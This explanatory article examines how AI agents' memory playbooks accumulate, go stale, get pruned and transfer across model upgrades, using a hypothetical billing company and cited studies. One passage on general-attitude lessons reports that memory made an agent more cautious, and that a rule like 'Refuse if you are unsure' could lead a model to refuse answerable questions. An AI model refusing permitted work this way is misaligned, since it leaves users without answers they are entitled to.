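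More importantly, the studies measured the people who took part in the reviews. A soldier who has talked through a failed river crossing remembers the crossing as well as the conclusion. An agent's next run has only what the last run wrote, like a NASA manager reading another centre's entry. The strong results for reviews are therefore weak evidence that written notes will help an agent.

### The same steps in an agent's memory store

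Lessons are much easier to collect from agents than from people. An agent has no career to protect and doesn't move to another project before writing its report, and the harness can require a lesson after every run. The danger is collecting too many. If 1,000 agents each did 20 tasks a day and saved one lesson for every hundred tasks, they would add 200 lessons a day, which is as many as NASA's centres submitted in more than four years.

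Agents write too many lessons for anyone to put them all through NASA's five stages of checking. Most agent stores have no committees or experts to review lessons, and the agent that wrote a lesson is often its only judge. Copilot is a partial exception because it checks each fact against the current code. Human systems could tolerate some bad entries because few people read them. A manager who found an irrelevant lesson in NASA's database could ignore it, but agents tend to follow the lessons they load, so an unchecked entry does more damage.

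Agents have the clearest advantage in reading lessons, because a harness can put an entry in front of every agent before work starts, whether or not the agent would have looked for it. In *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems* (2000), Weber, Aha and colleagues criticised most lessons databases of their time for being passive and separate from the work, and argued for software that brings lessons to people. In another paper, Aha, Weber and colleagues also criticised systems that fail to deliver lessons when and where users need them. Claude Code's rules that load when the agent opens a certain folder are a modern version of active delivery.

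The advantage shrinks as the store grows. If NASA's 900 lessons averaged 300 words each, they would total roughly 360,000 tokens, about 26 times the length of the playbook that ACE added to each call in its AppWorld test. An agent with a store that size would have to search it, and a search can return the wrong entries or miss the right one, as NASA's managers found.

Agents also can't ask about the context of a lesson, because the run that wrote it has ended. The Marines who called colleagues in the Air Force could ask what kind of mission a lesson came from and whether it would apply to theirs. NASA's managers probably preferred colleagues to the database for the same reason. For an agent, the nearest substitute is a link from each lesson to the transcript of the run that produced it.

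NASA tracked monthly visits and searches in its lessons-learned system, but not how often anybody applied a lesson to a project. A company's log of the lessons its agents loaded would be equally weak evidence of the lessons' value, unless the company also compared runs with and without them.

Agents do nothing to close the gap between a lesson observed and a lesson learned. An agent that reads "Reset the test database before running the billing tests" every morning avoids the failure each time, so the company may never fix the test command. When a script, an automatic test or a permission setting could handle what a note describes, a developer should make that change, confirm that the failure has stopped, and then consider removing the note.

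Army analysts picked one serious kind of failure, friendly fire, counted how often it happened, changed the training and counted again. The billing company could do the same with its ten most frequent failures each month. If the playbook keeps growing while those counts stay the same, the agents are recording problems that nobody has fixed.

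## How do playbooks go stale or grow too long, and what should be forgotten?

A growing playbook can start to do harm even if every line was right when an agent wrote it. The workplace can change, lessons can conflict with one another, or there can be too many of them. A new base model can also make good lessons unnecessary, and some lessons are false from the start.

Suppose the billing company's playbook has grown to 400 lines in a year.

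- **An outdated lesson.** Line 40 reads "Refunds over £100 need finance's approval." This was true in January, but finance raised the limit to £250 in March. Agents still send refunds of £150 for approval. Customers wait longer, but no test fails and the transcripts look normal.
- **Two lessons that conflict.** Line 85 reads "Round each invoice line to the penny," and line 230 reads "Round only the invoice total." Both are correct, because one customer's contract requires line-by-line rounding and everyone else's invoices follow the other rule. Neither line names the customer, so an agent may follow either one.
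- **A lesson lost in a long playbook.** Line 312 reads "Freeze invoice numbering before the year-end tax run." If the harness loads only the first 200 lines, as Claude Code does with its memory index, agents never see this one. If it loads all 400, they may overlook it.

Deleting the refund line would fix that problem. The older rounding line should stay, but each rounding line needs to name the customer it applies to. The year-end line is fine as it is, but the agent has to see it in the right week.

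### What happens as the text gets longer

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked twenty models to write a business report while following up to 500 instructions, each requiring a particular keyword. With all 500, the best model followed only 68 percent. Models also tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list. At that 68 percent rate, an agent whose task depended on three lines of its playbook would follow all three only about 31 percent of the time.

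Newer models probably do better than those from mid-2025. The test also differs from using a playbook, because every keyword applied to the report, whereas an agent with a playbook has to pick out the few lines that apply to the current ticket.

Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, varied how much past experience an agent read before each task. They tested a 36-billion-parameter open model on mathematics, online shopping and software bugs. Adding more raw transcripts could lower performance once the prompt became very long. Short lessons drawn from the same transcripts held up better and took fewer tokens to reach the same score. On mathematics, however, full worked solutions did slightly better than lessons, perhaps because a solution contains little besides the reasoning.

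ACE, which adds lessons one by one, limits growth by removing near-duplicates. This step doesn't look for outdated lessons, and it can make conflicts between lessons worse. "Refunds over £100 need approval" and "Refunds over £250 need approval" are almost identical by the usual measure of similarity, so a program might treat them as duplicates and keep the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the threshold for removing duplicates made only a modest difference to ACE's scores, but their tests didn't include rules that change.

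### A sheet that shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122

Asking a model to rewrite the whole playbook in shorter form risks losing too much of it, which Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They saw this when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld.

| Point in the run | Length of the sheet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without any sheet | 0 tokens | 63.7 |
| After 60 updates | 18,282 tokens | 66.7 |
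| After the next update | 122 tokens | 57.1 |

Sixty updates to the agent's notes had raised its accuracy by 3 points. A single rewrite then cut the notes to 122 tokens, roughly 90 words, and accuracy fell by 9.6 points, to below its level with no notes. Zhang and colleagues chose this one run to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often a collapse happens.

They also describe a slower version, which they call brevity bias, where repeated rewriting tends to produce short, general advice. In a study they cite on prompts for writing software tests, the rewriting kept producing near-identical instructions that a model doesn't need a playbook to know, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

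Rewriting a long sheet also takes a lot of time and money. On the test in which a model labels terms in company filings, Dynamic Cheatsheet took about 18 hours and $17.70 to work through the questions, while ACE took about an hour and a half and $2.90.

A program could catch most collapses by holding any update that removes, say, more than a fifth of the text until a person reviews it. Saved versions, like those in Managed Agents, would let a developer restore the 18,282-token sheet. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, those versions can't be changed. This is a drawback if a company has to erase a customer's personal data, because deleting it from the current version leaves it in the older ones.

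### 413 files and one badge

Anthropic's *Pokémon Red* comparison is now the usual example of notes growing too long. Anthropic compared two models after about 10,000 steps, each of which could save notes to a folder and read them later. The sizes come from РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (early 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
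| Folders | 225 | 3 |
| Characters | About 978,000 | About 43,400 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7's notes came to about 245,000 tokens (at four characters per token), more than its context window could hold. It often opened a new file for each battle, item and character. The game state kept changing, so these records soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. According to Qubit, it once created and deleted files for 17 steps in a row without making a move in the game.

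Fable 5 left out anything it could read off the screen, such as its money or its position on the map. It wrote down strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost.

According to Qubit, Anthropic attributes Fable 5's lead to this choice of what to write down, but the published accounts don't show how much of the three-badge gap comes from the notes. The models are more than a year apart, and Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that Anthropic compared only one game per model. The 17 steps make up less than 0.2 percent of the run, so that episode alone can't explain much of the gap. A forum post, *on getting unstuck*, credits gradual improvements in several areas at once for Claude's progress in the game, including better spatial reasoning and less fixation on one plan.

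Fable 5 may also have known more about the game beforehand. *The Brave Wanderer*, a hobbyist's write-up of Fable 5 playing the remake *Pokémon FireRed*, attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised walkthroughs. The model wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game showed it.

Anthropic could measure the effect of the notes by giving Fable 5 the 413 files or by deleting its own ten, but neither test appears in the published accounts. The comparison does support a sensible rule of leaving out whatever the screen already shows, because such a note can only be redundant or wrong. According to Qubit, Anthropic's stronger models also did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them choose the content.

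### Six rules for forgetting, applied to three lessons

Every rule for forgetting relies on a guess about which notes will matter later. The table applies six common rules to the billing playbook in November. Every day, agents use the line about resetting the test database, and it is still true. They use the outdated refund limit every week. They last used the year-end line in January.

| Rule | Database reset (true) | £100 refund limit (outdated) | Year-end numbering (true) |
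|---|---|---|---|
| Load the first 200 lines | Stays if it is near the top | Stays, on line 40 | Never loads, on line 312 |
| Delete notes unused for 28 days | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
| Delete notes whose score has faded | Stays | Stays | Probably disappears |
| Delete the least-used notes | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
| Re-check each note against its source | Stays | Agent corrects it if it can read finance's current rules | Stays if the source still exists |
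| Merge notes in an offline review | Stays | Model corrects it if a transcript mentions the new limit | May vanish into a general line about tax |

The first four rules keep the wrong line and delete the one that would prevent a serious mistake, because they choose lines by position or use. Neither shows whether a lesson is true.

#### Size caps

A length cap is easy to enforce, but it can leave out useful lessons. *How AI Agents Remember Things* (2026) describes the memory of OpenClaw, an assistant agent, as a main file that loads into every prompt, with a recommended limit of 200 lines, and a log for each day. OpenClaw never deletes from the daily logs, but it loads only today's and yesterday's, so a lesson from Monday no longer loads on Wednesday unless the agent has copied it to the main file. In the Continual-ARC tests, the agent never did this unprompted.

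A cap works better when each kind of note has its own space. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports on AgenticSTS, an agent that plays a card game with hundreds of decisions per run. For each decision, the program builds a new prompt from five parts: fixed instructions, the current state, relevant game rules, summaries of earlier runs, and tactical skills that fit the situation. The prompt leaves out the agent's growing log, so it stays short however long the game lasts. The agent won 3 of 10 games without the memory parts and 6 of 10 with the skills. If the skills did nothing, a gap that large would turn up in more than a third of such experiments, so the result is only suggestive.

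#### Expiry dates

According to GitHub's documentation in early 2026, Copilot's stored memories expired after 28 days unless Copilot saved them again after using them. This rule removes facts about code that nobody works on any more, but it also removes true facts that agents need less than once a month.

*State & Memory Management*, an unsigned guide to building agents, recommends putting expiry dates on facts that change often. The right date depends on the note. "The tax-rate service is down, so use last week's table" should expire after a few days, while a note about year-end would need to last more than twelve months. Whoever writes a note often can't know how long it will stay true.

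#### Scores that fade

The best-known fading score comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues had language models play the residents of a small simulated town. To decide which memories a character should recall, their program added three numbers:

$$\text{score} = 0.995^{\,h} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Here $h$ is the number of simulated hours since the character last recalled the memory. A model rates importance when it stores the memory, and relevance is the similarity between the memory and the present situation. The program scales each part from 0 to 1. The first part halves about every 138 hours, or just under six days.

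Suppose the billing company uses this formula, and in January a ticket arrives about closing the tax year. Agents last used the year-end line a year ago and the database line yesterday.

| | Fading part | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end numbering | $0.995^{8760} \approx 0$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Database reset | $0.995^{24} \approx 0.89$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.69 |

The database line ranks higher, although the other line is more important and much more relevant. If the harness had room for only one line, the agent would get the wrong one. A larger weight on relevance would fix this case.

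Park and colleagues used the score to choose what to recall. Using it to choose what to delete is riskier. A clean-up program runs when no ticket is open, so it can't include relevance in the score. Without relevance, the scores would be 0.80 and 1.39. The outdated refund limit would also score well, because each use resets $h$ to zero.

#### Use counts

Counting uses alone has the same fault. Xiong and colleagues' rule for deleting unhelpful cases partly avoided this problem, because the rule kept cases that the agent had never needed.

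Deleting rarely used cases as well did not make the health-records agent perform worse. But all the questions were of one kind, and the sequence was short compared with a year's work. A lesson that matters in one task out of 5,000 has only a 2.4 percent chance of coming up in a test of 120 tasks, the length of the longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench. Experiments of this size will nearly always make deleting rare lessons look harmless.

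#### Re-checking against the source

Of the six rules, only re-checking directly tests whether a note is still true. Copilot checks each fact against the code it cites, but it could still discard a true fact if a developer moves that code to another folder and the program can't find it. The refund limit may not appear in the code, so the company could store the address of finance's policy page beside the line and have an agent read the page every month.

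Some notes don't need to be checked on a schedule because using them after they go stale causes an immediate error. In Continual Learning Bench's database sequence, for example, a query that uses a renamed table's old name fails at once after the migration. The outdated price column is more dangerous because queries that use it still return numbers, so the error can go unnoticed.

#### Merging in an offline review

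Offline review can correct, combine and move notes as well as delete them. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes Anthropic's version as removing duplicates and outdated entries. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reports that developers can apply the changes automatically or review them first.

In a test on documents about company mergers, Claude answered 87 percent of questions that required connecting several sources when it used a wiki it had built through dreaming, compared with 73 percent when it searched the documents directly, according to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026). Dreaming can join facts that a search would return separately.

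Any summary leaves things out, which may be why Claude's wiki of 350,000 company documents did worse by itself than a search of the originals. AAIF's *Agent memory* notes that compaction also loses details, and that OpenClaw can ask the agent to save important ones to files before a summary replaces them.

Shen and colleagues tested merging lessons with a program instead of a model's judgement. The program grouped similar lessons into clusters and kept only the lesson closest to each cluster's centre. Medium-sized stores did better than the full store, while very small ones did clearly worse. The medium-sized stores did better even though the lessons they returned resembled the current task less. Shen and colleagues attribute this to variety, because a full store tends to return several versions of one lesson.

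Keeping only the lesson nearest the centre of each cluster can discard unusual lessons. For example, four lessons might sit at positions 1, 2, 3 and 6 on a line, with the first three about running tests and the last about the year-end. If the program puts them all in one cluster, the centre is at 3, so it keeps the lesson there and deletes the rest, including the year-end lesson, which nothing else in the store resembles. With two clusters, the year-end lesson would have its own and be kept. Whether a rare lesson survives can therefore depend on how many clusters someone chose.

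### The lesson that matters once a year

How often agents use a lesson is only half of its value. A simple estimate of what it is worth to have a lesson in the context window on any one run is

$$\text{value} = p \times b - c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the run needs the lesson, $b$ is what the lesson saves when it does, and $c$ is the cost of carrying it, including the attention it takes from other lines. Suppose half of all runs need the database reset, which saves £5 of computing and staff time. That is worth £2.50 a run before costs. If one run in 5,000 needs the year-end line, and forgetting it costs £20,000 in reissued invoices, the line is worth £4 a run. A use count would rank it 2,500 times lower than the database line.

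Nobody has measured $b$ for most lessons, and the agent that wrote the line may not know how much harm a mistake would have done, though someone at the company often does. A developer could mark a handful of lines that no automatic rule may delete and set a date for a person to check them.

The year-end line also doesn't need to load on the other 4,999 runs. Portfolio reports that dreaming keeps frequently used information at hand and moves details that agents seldom need into searchable files. That is safer than deletion, but the agent still has to search for the line at the right moment. The company can remove that risk by having the harness load the line whenever an agent opens the tax-run folder or December begins. Better still, a developer could change the tax program so that it won't start until someone has frozen the numbering, and then delete the line.

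## What happens to a playbook when the model underneath is replaced?

A playbook can outlast the model that wrote it. If the billing company moves its agents to a newer base model in December, the line about resetting the test database will still be true. But some other lines may only correct the old model's recurring mistakes, and these could hold the new model back.

### Lessons about the workplace and lessons about the model

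"The staging server needs a reset before each release" describes the private copy of the software where the company tests changes, so it holds for any model or human developer. But an agent may have saved "Always plan in three steps before coding" after several runs in which the old model started editing too early. A newer model might plan well without this instruction, which would then make it write three steps before correcting a spelling mistake.

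The wording of a lesson doesn't always show which kind it is. "Run the billing tests one file at a time" may have been written because the tests share a database and interfere with one another, or because the old model lost track of failures in long output. The company should keep the line in the first case and can probably drop it in the second, but it would need the transcript behind the line to know which case applies.

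A quick way to sort the lines is to ask whether somebody could check each one without running an agent. A developer can look at the staging server, but can check the advice about planning only by watching a model work. For doubtful lines, the company can compare success with and without the lesson, once for the old model and once for the new one. With invented success rates, the two lessons might look like this:

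| Lesson | Old model without it | Old model with it | New model without it | New model with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the staging server | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Plan in three steps | 50% | 60% | 60% | 55% |

The reset adds 20 points for both models. Planning in three steps raises the old model's score by 10 points and lowers the new model's by 5. A true fact about the workplace can also stop raising the score if the new model discovers it on its own in every run. Having the fact written down may still save time, so the company should compare the number of steps as well as the success rate before deleting it from the playbook.

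Lessons that change an agent's general attitude need particular care. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tested memory from one set of questions on another, where the agent had to recognise questions it could not answer. Memory from the first set often made the agent more cautious without reliably improving its judgement. The lesson "Refuse if you are unsure" might have helped an overconfident old model, but it could make a new model that is already careful refuse questions it can answer.

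### Instructions written for an older model

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what Claude can't do alone, and that these go out of date as Claude improves. It also describes models as grown more than built, with abilities their makers can't always predict. A company therefore can't rely on a new model's description to learn which lines of its playbook are no longer needed.

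Lorica reports that in Anthropic's November experiments on memory, older models sometimes needed explicit instructions to read their notes, test their assumptions and save only verified findings. Such instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Stronger models often managed their memory better with broad goals than with detailed rules. According to IT之家, they could reflect on a failure, check an explanation and write down a rule without being told to.

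Instructions that greatly helped the older model would therefore mostly tell a stronger one to do what it already does. Lorica gives no figure for how much detailed rules hurt the stronger models, so the harm may be small. People wrote these instructions, whereas an agent writes its own lessons, but a model reads both as text in its context window. Lorica advises reviewing memory instructions whenever the model changes.

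Deleting the whole playbook would be a mistake too. 박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.564 without memory and about 0.82 with it on the database sequence from Continual Learning Bench. The newer Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory, so the old model with notes beat the new one without them. On this sequence, an agent mostly learns about the database, which stays the same when the model is replaced. But each model wrote its own notes, so the results don't show how well Opus 5.5 would have used those of Opus 5.

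### Notes from one model, read by another

Few studies have tested how well one model can use notes written by another. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) is the most careful. Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial work histories, each with 160 questions about facts, changes and contradictions. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each condensed every history into notes, then answered the questions from their own notes and from the other model's.

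| What the model read | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen's notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| The full history | 71.2% | 91.1% |

Llama gained 9.9 points by reading Qwen's notes instead of its own, while Qwen lost 13.3 points by reading Llama's. Goyal and Ray express this as the share of its own-notes score that a model retains with inherited notes:

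$$\text{retained} = \frac{\text{score with inherited notes} - \text{chance}}{\text{score with own notes} - \text{chance}}$$

Since chance is practically zero here, Qwen retained about 72 percent and Llama about 126 percent. Averaging the two directions would hide both changes.

The table also suggests that differences in style between the two models mattered little. Qwen's notes gave nearly the same accuracy with either reader, and Llama's notes gave lower accuracy with both. In a preliminary check with a larger size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the passages needed for the answers, compared with 64.5 percent for Llama's, although Llama's took up more space. In a partial test, rewriting notes in the new reader's style recovered none of the lost accuracy. A company that replaced Llama with Qwen and kept the old notes would see accuracy fall from 37.6 to 33.9 percent, even though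 Qwen is much better at answering from the full history.

Facts in a fixed format moved between models with almost no loss of accuracy. Goyal and Ray also had the models fill in records such as "project A, deadline, Friday", using a list of allowed fields. Changing which model wrote the records altered accuracy by about 0.1 points or less, and accuracy was between 84 and 99 percent throughout. The researchers designed the fields around this workload, which made the task easier, and a lesson about how to approach a job wouldn't fit into such a record.

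The study used only two small models, and neither was a newer version of the other. The notes also contained facts rather than advice, so the study doesn't test the kind of lesson most likely to be specific to one model.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) comes closer to that question by testing memories that coding agents drew from earlier tasks. GPT-5-mini's memories helped the weaker Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2, and theirs helped GPT-5-mini, but agents did best with memories they had generated themselves. The paper attributes the gains to general coding guidelines and knowledge of the test environment, and suggests that the remaining gap between borrowed and self-generated memories may come from biases specific to each model.

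The results were similar in *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), where a model corrects a speech recogniser's output. On one dataset, a memory written by a MiniMax model cut the share of wrong words from 6.68 to 6.08 percent when Claude read it. Claude's own memory did better on that dataset, but on another it led Claude to change too much. When the recogniser made very few errors, Claude did best with no memory at all.

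Goyal and Ray cite two earlier studies with conflicting results. Chang and colleagues found that simply handing one agent's memory to another could lower performance. Xia and colleagues built memories with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave them to two small Qwen models, and found only small differences between the two sources.

On this evidence, inherited notes are usually better than none if they contain facts or general working methods. But they can be much worse than the notes the new model would write itself, especially if the old model wrote poor notes, which is likely when a company is moving to a stronger model.

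### A predecessor's notes

Companies change models to get better results, lower costs, faster answers or longer context windows. They also have to change when a provider retires a model it hosts, whether or not their playbooks are ready. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can keep it indefinitely, but misses any improvements in newer ones. Goyal and Ray point out that a memory store may take months or years to build, while the models that use it change much sooner.

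The new model is like an employee who inherits her predecessor's notes. She didn't see the events behind them, and some of the advice suits the predecessor more than the job. For example, "Draft difficult emails the night before" may have been good advice because the predecessor wrote badly in the mornings.

The comparison fails, mostly to the agent's disadvantage. The employee would probably ignore the advice about emails, but an agent might follow it. She can also call her predecessor to ask why a rule exists, but once a provider has withdrawn a model, nobody can run it again to find out why it needed one. Staff usually leave one at a time, so colleagues remain who know which notes are out of date, whereas a company can switch a thousand agents to a new model in one afternoon.

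An agent has the advantage when it comes to testing, because the company can rerun old tickets without the inherited notes.

### What to do at an upgrade

The table shows the estimated cost of four measures for the billing company if a ticket uses as many input tokens as a task in ACE's AppWorld test (172,000 without a playbook, 366,000 with one).

| Measure | Approximate cost | What it leaves open |
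|---|---|---|
| Record which model wrote each lesson | A few words per lesson, kept outside the prompt | Whether the lesson is about the model or the workplace |
| Run the new model on 200 old tickets with the playbook and without it | 400 runs, 108 million input tokens | Which lessons helped or did harm |
| Leave out groups of lessons at random | 684 runs, 184 million input tokens | The effect of any single lesson |
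| Rewrite the playbook from transcripts | 227 million tokens, the average for one ACE playbook in Pham and colleagues' study | Whether the new playbook is better |

Recording which model wrote the notes is the easiest measure, but it has to start before the upgrade. Goyal and Ray also recommend recording the instructions that produced the notes and the settings of the search index. If two different models wrote the same lesson separately, it is more likely to be about the workplace, although both may have misread the same evidence.

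Before a switch, the company should at least compare results with and without the playbook. With 400 runs, the standard error is at most about 5 percentage points, so the company would notice a 10-point loss but could miss a 3-point one. Goyal and Ray propose a 20-question check after a migration, which can reveal a collapse but is less reliable than a larger experiment. If the old model is still available, the company should also run it on the same tickets with the playbook and save the scores, because it can't do so once the model is gone.

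If the playbook helps less than it used to, the company can find which lines are responsible by including groups of lines at random. It can use fewer tokens by putting every line about how to work, such as the one about planning, into a single group and running the 200 tickets with and without that group. This takat most 146 million input tokens and leaves the facts about the workplace unchanged. The group might contain one useful line among many bad ones, but lines of this kind are also the easiest for the new model to rediscover from its own failures.

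Rewriting makes most sense when the old notes left out a lot. In Goyal and Ray's tests, rewriting from the notes alone never recovered 90 percent of the accuracy that the new model got from its own notes. With the original transcripts, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 per success. Llama never did, because it always hit its output limit before finishing. A company should therefore test its chosen model on a few transcripts before relying on them as a backup. Keeping transcripts also creates a privacy risk, so Goyal and Ray advise encrypting them, limiting who can read them and setting a date for deletion.

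Moving to a cheaper model could lower the quality of all future notes, even if that model handles today's tickets well. In *evaluating memory in production agents*, a test by Letta, which sells agent memory, weaker models made minimal edits that left outdated and contradictory notes in place. OpenAI's smaller models did much worse when they had to rewrite memory than when they only had to use information they were given.

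Old transcripts may also be less useful than hoped. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026), whose company had built a product around saved transcripts, reports that letting agents search them didn't improve results on software tasks when the agents had other sources of context. Searching them automatically for lessons didn't help much either, unless a person took part. This is one company's experience, without published figures.

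If the company changes its embedding model, it also has to rebuild its search index. When Goyal and Ray replaced one embedding model with its next version, answers from retrieved passages were right 42.6 percent of the time with the old index, 47.5 percent with a half-rebuilt index, and 54.5 percent with a fully rebuilt one. Both versions produce embeddings of the same length, so the half-rebuilt index caused no error message. Rebuilding cost about $0.013 per history.

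Transcripts from the old model also record its weaknesses. If the old model often started coding too early, a model that reviews those runs will probably write "Always plan in three steps before coding" again. The company can avoid this by taking only facts about the workplace from the old transcripts and letting the new model write advice on how to work from its own runs.
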